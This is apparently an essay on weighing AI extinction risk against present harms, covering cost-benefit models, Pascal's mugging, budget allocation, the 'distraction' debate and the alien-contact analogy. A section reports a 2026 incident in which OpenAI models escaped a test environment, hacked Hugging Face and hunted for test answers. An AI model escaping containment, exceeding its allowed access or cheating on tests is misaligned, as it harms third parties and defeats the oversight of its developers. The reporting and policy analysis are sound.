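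With his starting assumptions, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% for the century would also make it zero.

The model is good evidence that a 1% chance of extinction would justify spending large sums if money could reduce it. But Jones assumes the effect of the money, and the model doesn't specify what it would buy. US output is about $28 trillion a year, so 15.8% is more than $4 trillion, and safety research probably couldn't absorb even a small part of this. His figures imply a cost of about $130 trillion for each percentage point of risk removed, compared with $4 trillion under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption. These two careful analyses both recommend more spending but differ more than thirtyfold on what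 the money achieves, partly because Shulman and Thornley's programme is much smaller and aimed mostly at other dangers.

Counting only living people can favour building superintelligence, because they may also gain from it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to a risky operation for a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and ends ageing. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

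This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the threshold falls to 33%. With the original lifespans and a 3% discount rate, it is about 44%. The simplest model offers only a choice between now and never. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety improves, the best policy is often a delay, though usually of less than ten years. The mathematician Olle Häggström, reviewing the paper in *Full speed ahead*, finds its case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. But even someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions has a strong reason to put resources into safety, because the 1,400 years they expect to live if things go well give them far more to lose.

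### Does a persistently high risk make prevention less valuable?

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction can make preventing it less valuable, because humanity would probably not last long anyway. One might expect the opposite, that once future generations count, prevention matters more when extinction is more likely.

In his Simple Model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is

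*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If humanity survives this century, the future beyond it is worth only four centuries at a risk of 20% per century, but nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Suppose that someone reduces this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If a century is worth *v*, survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. Multiplying the gain in survival chance by this total gives *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth no more than one century.

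These values rise if the future is better than the present, but a high risk still keeps them low. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2% but only half a century when it is 20%. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is also worth only five-ninths of a century in the Simple Model when the risk is 20%.

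The main exception is what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should do a lot to improve those odds. The second will almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time left. Likewise, if humanity faces a 20% risk in each of two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries.

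Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon, because new technology keeps bringing new dangers. But he sets aside the most relevant possibility, that AI itself would end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, argues that superintelligence is a transition risk, one that people face only once. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, or people build it and survive, much of the risk may be over. A benign superintelligence might also suppress other dangers. The reply estimates a 5% or 10% chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival, but describes this as a subjective judgement.

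Uncertainty about the later risk also makes the future more valuable than a single average rate implies. Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances, which gives about 18%, rather than average the rates, which gives 0.4%.

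Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk has *astronomical* value, but his argument allows it to have a great deal of ordinary value. Suppose that 8 billion people are always alive, that the 5% chance of catastrophe returns every century, and that Effort B affects only this century. Under the Simple Model, removing one part in 100,000 of this century's risk is worth the same share of a century of human life, or 8 million years of life. If we count only people alive today, with 40 years left each, Effort B's 4,000 expected lives come to 160,000 years. Counting future generations therefore makes Effort B 50 times more valuable, even though the danger returns every century.

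### Tiny chances of vast harm

Effort B will almost certainly save nobody. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5% × 1/100,000, which is one in two million, and its 4,000 expected lives saved come entirely from that chance. Some people think chances this small should not decide what anyone does, however large the stakes.

*Pascal's Mugging*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the classic illustration. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be certain it is false, and the stranger can always name a bigger number. A few symbols can express a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high, and your doubt may not grow as fast as the number. In Bostrom's later dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the victim is Blaise Pascal himself, who is open to this kind of robbery because he is committed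 to maximising expected value.

Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give for disaster are far from tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that the relevant probability is instead the chance that your own action averts the catastrophe. If an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic for five dollars, paying would be foolish even though the disaster is likely.

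Lewis (2023), in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", notes that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million, and argues that risks around that size or larger should not raise the worry that a probability is too small to act on. Effort B's one in two million is close to that size. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, Effort B's effect is one in a billion, and the worry is much more reasonable.

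People can also make any sensible precaution look negligible by dividing it up. Looking both ways before crossing a road once barely changes anyone's chance of dying, but if nobody ever looked, cars would kill many more pedestrians. Lewis concludes that dismissing small probabilities one at a time leads people to reject efforts they would endorse as a whole. A reader of Thornley's post similarly argued that the comparison with the mugger fails for AI if many small contributions add up to a significant change in risk. A government that funds a research programme should therefore judge its total effect, even if each researcher's share is tiny.

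This defence works only if the contributions add up, and a thousand projects that each remove none of the risk will remove none of it together. Cancer research has regular breakthroughs that show progress, but one participant in the discussion under *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* objected that in AI safety it is harder both to make a difference and to know whether you have.

No general rule solves the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who can repeatedly exchange a prize for a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely. Accepting every exchange leads to what they call recklessness, a willingness to give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Refusing at some point means turning down a gain, however large, to avoid a trivial increase in risk, which they call timidity. Both have serious drawbacks,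 so someone who declines to fund Effort B because its chance of success is small has to say where the cut-off lies and why a slightly larger chance would be acceptable.

### Deserving investigation and deserving priority

Price argues that the worse a possible harm would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Institutions that deal with familiar risks already work this way. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily.

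Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, *Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude standard. By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger from AI would have to be extremely sure of being right, and Price thinks few critics have weighed the chance that they are mistaken.

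This is a strong argument for investigating superintelligence risk. It doesn't show that the risk should get more money than car crashes or chatbots that harm vulnerable users, because a danger can be worth investigating even if the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere.

Effort A and Effort B show how the two judgements can differ. Suppose each costs $1 million and a funder can repeat either one with the same result. The funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the probability of catastrophe is 5%, and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%. Effort B then saves an expected 0.1 × 4,000 + 0.9 × 8 ≈ 407 lives, fewer than Effort A's 500. A funder who has $100 million and must decide today should spend all of it on Effort A, saving 50,000 lives.

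Now suppose that a $5 million study could reveal which probability is right. The funder would spend the remaining $95 million on Effort B if the danger proved serious and on Effort A otherwise. Each million would save an expected 850 lives (0.1 × 4,000 + 0.9 × 500), or 80,750 in total. In this case, it would make sense to investigate the risk from superintelligence before giving it priority. No real study could settle the question so cleanly, and a less informative one would be worth less. But research that gave funders even a rough idea of how well safety methods carry over to more capable models could redirect far more money than it cost.

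### Splitting a budget

So far the comparison has been about how to spend the next million dollars, but a government or large foundation has to divide a whole budget. Each danger becomes harder to reduce as spending on it rises, because the cheap remedies run out and the remaining ones often overlap with them. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

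As in the earlier calculation about hedging, suppose that every doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that this follows if importance and tractability stay constant as spending grows. If *x* is the total spent on present dangers and *y* the total spent on superintelligence, the benefit is then

*a* ln *x* + *b* ln *y*,

where *a* and *b* are each danger's importance times its tractability. The next dollar does *a*/*x* of good in one place and *b*/*y* in the other. The best split makes these equal, so spending should be in the ratio *a* to *b*. In an example from *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, one cause is 300 times larger than another, but the smaller one is 100 times more tractable. The smaller cause should get a third as much money as the larger.

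Dividing a budget this way makes the answer less sensitive to a disputed probability. Suppose that *b* is three times *a*, so that superintelligence should get 75% of the money. If its probability turns out to be a tenth of what people thought, *b* falls to 0.3 times *a* and the share falls to 23%. If the whole budget went wherever the first dollar did the most good, the same revision would cut the share from 100% to zero.

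The ratio applies to everyone's spending combined, so a single funder may still be right to fund only one danger. Suppose others already spend $60 million on present dangers and $10 million on superintelligence, and a foundation has another $100 million. If *b* is three times *a*, the ideal division of the $170 million is $42.5 million for present dangers and $127.5 million for superintelligence. Present dangers already have more than that, so the foundation should give everything to superintelligence. If others instead spent $60 million on superintelligence and $10 million on present dangers, the foundation should give $32.5 million to present dangers and $67.5 million to superintelligence.

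Some efforts don't have diminishing returns. A campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons may achieve nothing until enough governments agree, so half the necessary money could produce much less than half the result. Splitting a budget evenly between two such campaigns could leave both underfunded. The formula also assumes that money spent on one danger does nothing about the other, which is wrong whenever the same test, safeguard or law reduces both.

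## Do the two kinds of danger compete for attention, or share causes and remedies?

Critics of the superintelligence debate often say that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. In 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her and cites a similar complaint from Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta. Clegg's complaint fits poorly with some critics' further claim that talk of extinction suits the AI companies, because he worked for one.

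The argument has four premises:

1. Talk of extinction makes the public less concerned about present harms.
2. It draws money and researchers away from reducing those harms.
3. It takes up lawmakers' time that would otherwise go to them.
4. With less concern, money or lawmaking, people suffer more of those harms than they otherwise would.

Any one of the first three claims is enough if the fourth is also true. None of them is about whether AI could cause extinction. If the danger is as large as Hinton thinks, it may be right to move some money towards reducing it, and few people would call that a distraction. The argument therefore appeals mainly to people who think the danger is tiny or that talking about it does nothing to reduce it.

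### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first premise in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

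In the first experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two others, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

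| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | +0.28* (5-point scale) | Not asked | +0.25* (5-point), +0.31 (10-point) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18* (5-point) | Not asked | +0.12 (5-point), +0.14 (10-point) |
| Likelihood of present harms | Not asked | +0.36 (10-point) | +0.07 (10-point) |
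| Impact of present harms | Not asked | −0.42 (10-point) | +0.11 (10-point) |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up, though only one increase is clearly more than chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

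The one fall is what the critics would predict, and it only just missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). It did not recur in the third experiment, where the *p*-value of 0.45 before correction implies a 95% margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall of 0.42 is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the people in the second experiment were British, and the third included no British people.

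Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, so the results can't show whether an effect would fade or build up over years of coverage. Rating scales also let people give every danger a high score, whereas space on a newspaper's front page is limited. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the same study but goes too far in saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

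Extinction may also be a poor subject for holding people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

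Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, but that can't be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction. They also suggest that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives, which fits the results more closely. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked ones may persuade some people. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental-health score. People who say a message would make them sign a petition may also not sign it. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

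The two studies give the first premise little support. Extinction headlines don't seem to displace other concerns, and people worry more about nearer harms. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, yet they recommend campaigning on jobs and children.

Experts' concerns don't divide neatly between the two kinds of danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked them to choose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. Centralisation of power got 23.5% and disinformation 22.1%.

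### Money and researchers

The second premise could be true even if the first is false, because the public does not award research grants. Swoboda and colleagues examine one version of the second premise, that talk of extinction inflates investment in AI itself. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, when such talk was common. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding after the debate about extinction became prominent.

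The critics claim that work on present harms would have received more money without the interest in extinction, so continued funding doesn't refute them. If grants for that work grew by 10% in a year when they would otherwise have grown by 30%, something diverted money from it even though the total went up. Testing the claim would require comparing funders who became interested in extinction with similar funders who did not. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) accepts that funding heavily influences the split between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, but it analyses the content of their research and leaves funding to future studies.

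The critics' strongest argument is about funding. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories, or from academic groups that depend disproportionately on industry money. A company has good reason to prefer research on future systems to research on its current product. A study of teenagers who became suicidal while using its chatbot, unlike a study of superintelligence, could be evidence in a lawsuit next year. This bias doesn't require a conspiracy, and it could persist even if everyone involved sincerely feared extinction.

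*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a similar worry about whose harm receives attention. It argues that when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important AI risk, they overlook harm that poorer countries already suffer, such as misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

Competition for researchers is easier to see, because their time is limited. But the problems overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that researchers in both fields try to understand how opaque models reach their outputs and how people can supervise complex systems. Someone who builds a tool for reading a model's internal activity might use it to look for both racial bias and deception. A researcher who interviews the families of chatbot users has fewer skills that apply to superintelligence risk.

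### Lawmakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues test the third premise by looking at what politicians did after the debate about extinction became prominent. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs are real.

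Their examples are few and come from one state and one administration. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Still, the examples count against the claim that talk of extinction has crowded present harms out of politics altogether. So does the record in 2026, when members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligence while state attorneys general were suing OpenAI over harm to children. The two efforts hardly competed, because different institutions were making them.

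The critics have a stronger case within a single legislature, where committees can hold only a limited number of hearings. A company that wants to avoid costs this year can also welcome rules that apply only to systems it has not yet built. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such rules could distract from present harms, although they find little sign that politicians have taken this approach. Britain's House of Lords has nevertheless warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them from more immediate problems.

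Immediate dangers can also distract from longer-term ones. Covid-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation, according to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A government that deals only with the harm it can already see may never address the others.

### Present AI as a contributor to other catastrophes

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's main argument is that today's AI could be what Ord calls a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without causing one by itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might survive the war itself, but it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

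They describe several ways AI could have this effect. Rivalry over AI could raise tensions between nuclear-armed states and make a first strike more likely. Software that recommends false but engaging posts could lead people to refuse vaccines in a pandemic deadlier than Covid-19. AI could help someone design a dangerous germ. Automated surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The AI race could also encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and they could still be doing so when one of them builds something far more capable than today's models.

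These routes are plausible, but some may carry very little risk. For example, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the carbon dioxide from training AI, and cite a figure of 300 tonnes for one language model. That is less than one part in 100 million of the more than 35 billion tonnes the world emits each year. Training now takes far more computing, but even if one model emitted a thousand times as much, its share would be below one part in 100,000. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say they are not estimating AI's net effect, which would have to include its benefits, such as help with responding to a pandemic.

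A small contribution to a very large danger can still matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance this century of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and that AI-driven misinformation raises that chance to 1.01%. The expected loss from the increase is 800,000 lives, and counting only the direct victims of misinformation would miss it. If misinformation raises the chance only to 1.0001%, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and nobody has the evidence to choose between the two estimates.

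### A catastrophe without a single cause

Present harms might also combine to cause a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes this accumulative catastrophe from a decisive one, a single abrupt event typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

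Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system is powerful enough to destroy civilisation. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, criminals exploit insecure household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack using AI cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

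One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. This makes a global catastrophe easier to imagine, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. The world recovered from Covid-19, partly because the same connections let countries share research and vaccines.

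Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor the harms and simulate how they interact, but leaves open how to set the thresholds that would signal danger. Until someone sets them, the hypothesis will be hard to test, since almost any bad news about AI could count as a step towards collapse.

The distinction nevertheless weakens the common assumption that present harms and existential risks are separate. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Hinton said that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on present harms, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, some of the harms that concern Gebru could become existentially serious in combination, though Kasirzadeh does not claim that all of them could. A biased hiring program may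 never threaten civilisation, but its victims still have a claim to help.

The two kinds of catastrophe need different defences. To prevent a decisive one, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks governments can combine the two, though they would have to pay for both.

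### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the models left a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible.

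The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and reported no evidence of changes to its public models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report from OpenAI in August revealed that the agents had also entered other outside systems, and that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

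By most measures this incident was a present danger, since the models already existed, the effects were immediate and the harm was limited. But it also resembled the start of a loss of control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Headlines said that the AI had gone "rogue". Two experts largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what the word means. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the AI had not gone rogue, because someone gave it a task and it cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI had intended, and hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the test. He did not mean that the model had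 developed malicious goals.

Others objected to the word "rogue" because it protects the company. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that it draws some criticism away from OpenAI, even though people had decided to switch off the safeguards. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Gebru, that the press was discussing rogue models instead of what OpenAI had done. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, argued that humanlike language shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny. This is a different kind of distraction, in which the model gets attention that should go to the company that made it.

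Those who emphasise the agents' independence also have a point. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the attack showed the most autonomy yet seen in hacking with a language model. In *Going rogue*, Häggström calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

A company can be fully responsible for a system that acts with great autonomy. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood. Nobody would need to attribute motives to the chemical to hold the company to account. Why the agents behaved this way matters more for predicting the next incident than for assigning responsibility. A better test environment may be enough if OpenAI's main mistake was to build a leaky one, but if capable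 agents often look for ways around barriers, each new generation will need a stronger barrier.

The incident also bears on the distraction argument. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry he opened in September. Those warnings helped draw his attention to a harm that had already occurred. But a machine breaking out of its test environment looks a lot like the catastrophe they describe, so they would probably do less for someone wrongly denied benefits by a government agency's software.

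Competition between companies can also cause both kinds of danger. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, said that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. A firm loses customers to its rivals if it delays a release to improve its safeguards for teenagers or to build a more secure test environment.

### Measures that serve both aims

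Compulsory incident reporting is useful for both kinds of danger. It already lets a regulator check whether a car recall worked. For advanced AI, a public record of small failures of control would be the nearest thing to a reference class before superintelligence exists. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular independent testing. If such a rule had covered escapes from test environments, someone outside OpenAI might have learned of the company's earlier warning signs before the break-in. But the rule would depend on companies noticing the signs, and OpenAI missed several.

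Independent audits can also reveal faults of either kind, as long as the auditor decides where to look. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, and they published 91 pages on it. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Warning signs from weeks before the break-in may have fallen outside that period.

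Liability makes a company pay for the damage its systems cause. Hawley defended it at a Senate hearing on 30 September, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". A day earlier, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

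Having to pay damages after the event deters companies less when the harm is very large. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, whether it does $1 trillion of damage or $100 trillion, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Court orders and fines for dangerous conduct avoid this problem because they can apply before anyone suffers serious harm.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to laws that include safety tests before release and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators with the staff and legal powers to test a chatbot's effect on teenagers could also test a more capable model for dangerous behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that this hope may fail if politicians settle for something narrower. An age limit on chatbots, for example, might protect some children but would do almost nothing about superintelligence.

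### Measures that force a choice

A law that covers only the most capable models concentrates on catastrophic risk and leaves out most of the software used to decide who gets a job or a loan. Newsom similarly argued, in explaining his veto, that smaller, specialised models could prove just as disruptive as the largest ones. Extending the law to all systems would cover that software, but would spread the same inspectors over thousands of products.

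Another example is the bill that House members proposed after the July incident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Those powers could stop an agent that was attacking other companies' computers. But they would be a crude remedy for a chatbot that gives a few users terrible advice and helps millions of others, because a shutdown would take it away from everyone.

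Developers face such choices inside their laboratories. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. This could make today's models fairer, but on some views of existential risk it would be ineffective against that risk, and a team that spends six months on it can't spend that time on containment.

The hardest choice may be over access to powerful models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help it fight off the intrusion, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf concluded that defenders need wide access, within hours or even minutes, to tools almost as good as the attacker's. Models that anyone can download meet that need. But once thousands of people have copies, no government or company can recall them all, even if the model turns out to be able to help someone cause a catastrophe. A government can require reports and audits without deciding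 which danger is worse, but when it sets rules for releasing the strongest models, it has to weigh how much they would help defenders today against the chance of a mistake that nobody can reverse.

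## What does the comparison with alien contact claim, and which parts hold?

A government that sets rules for the strongest AI models has to judge systems that nobody has built yet. To make this easier, people often use an alien-contact analogy, in which they infer something about advanced AI from what contact with a superior alien civilisation would be like, though nobody has met one of those either. People use different versions of the analogy to support different conclusions, so it is possible to accept one version and reject the rest.

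### What each version argues for

The best-known version appeared in The Independent in 2014, in an article by Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They imagined a superior civilisation sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades", and humanity answering that it would leave the lights on. They thought people were treating AI in more or less this way, because little serious research on its risks went on outside a few non-profit institutes. They described AI as potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so the aliens in their analogy may be friendly. They concluded that people should prepare, and their argument doesn't rely on Hawking's separate warnings about real aliens.

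Russell used the idea again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME retells it, the aliens email to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari concluded instead that people could lose control to visitors who mean no harm. Fortune (2023) quotes him imagining an alien species due to arrive in five years. He said the aliens might be nice and might even cure cancer, but people would still be terrified because the aliens would take away our power to control the world.

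The aliens in Hinton's comparison are hostile. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports his view that people should be as concerned as if a telescope had shown them an invasion fleet about ten years away. He is arguing that the public is too calm. The abstract for his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, promised to speculate on why people are not more scared. He had suggested one reason in 2023, when he told The Spectator in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that it was as if aliens had already landed and nobody had quite realised, because they speak very good English.

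He has kept using the image this year, but with aliens that people create instead of an alien fleet. In May he gave a standing-room-only lecture, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026). In October, Constantin reports, he told the Guardian that "now we're creating alien beings" and that people have only a couple of years to adapt.

The blogger Scott Alexander used the comparison with alien contact to argue that uncertainty about AI is no reason for calm. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had said that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, any more than people could foresee those of printing or fire, and that society should "take the plunge". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien ship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, but it would be absurd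 to conclude that it must be harmless.

Russell has also compared building superintelligence to "inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever", though he added that it was only "sort of like that". *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) includes the remark in a list of examples. The comparison suggests that control would be hard, since a species more capable than its masters might not serve them for long.

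### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy uses a source, here the aliens, to draw a conclusion about a target, here AI. Its premises are that the two are alike in some known ways and that the source has a further feature. Its conclusion is that the target plausibly has that feature too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

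Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out arguments by analogy in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The rows show whether the two cases match, and the columns show how the features within each case are connected. A row can contain a known similarity, a known difference, or a feature of the source that the target may or may not share.

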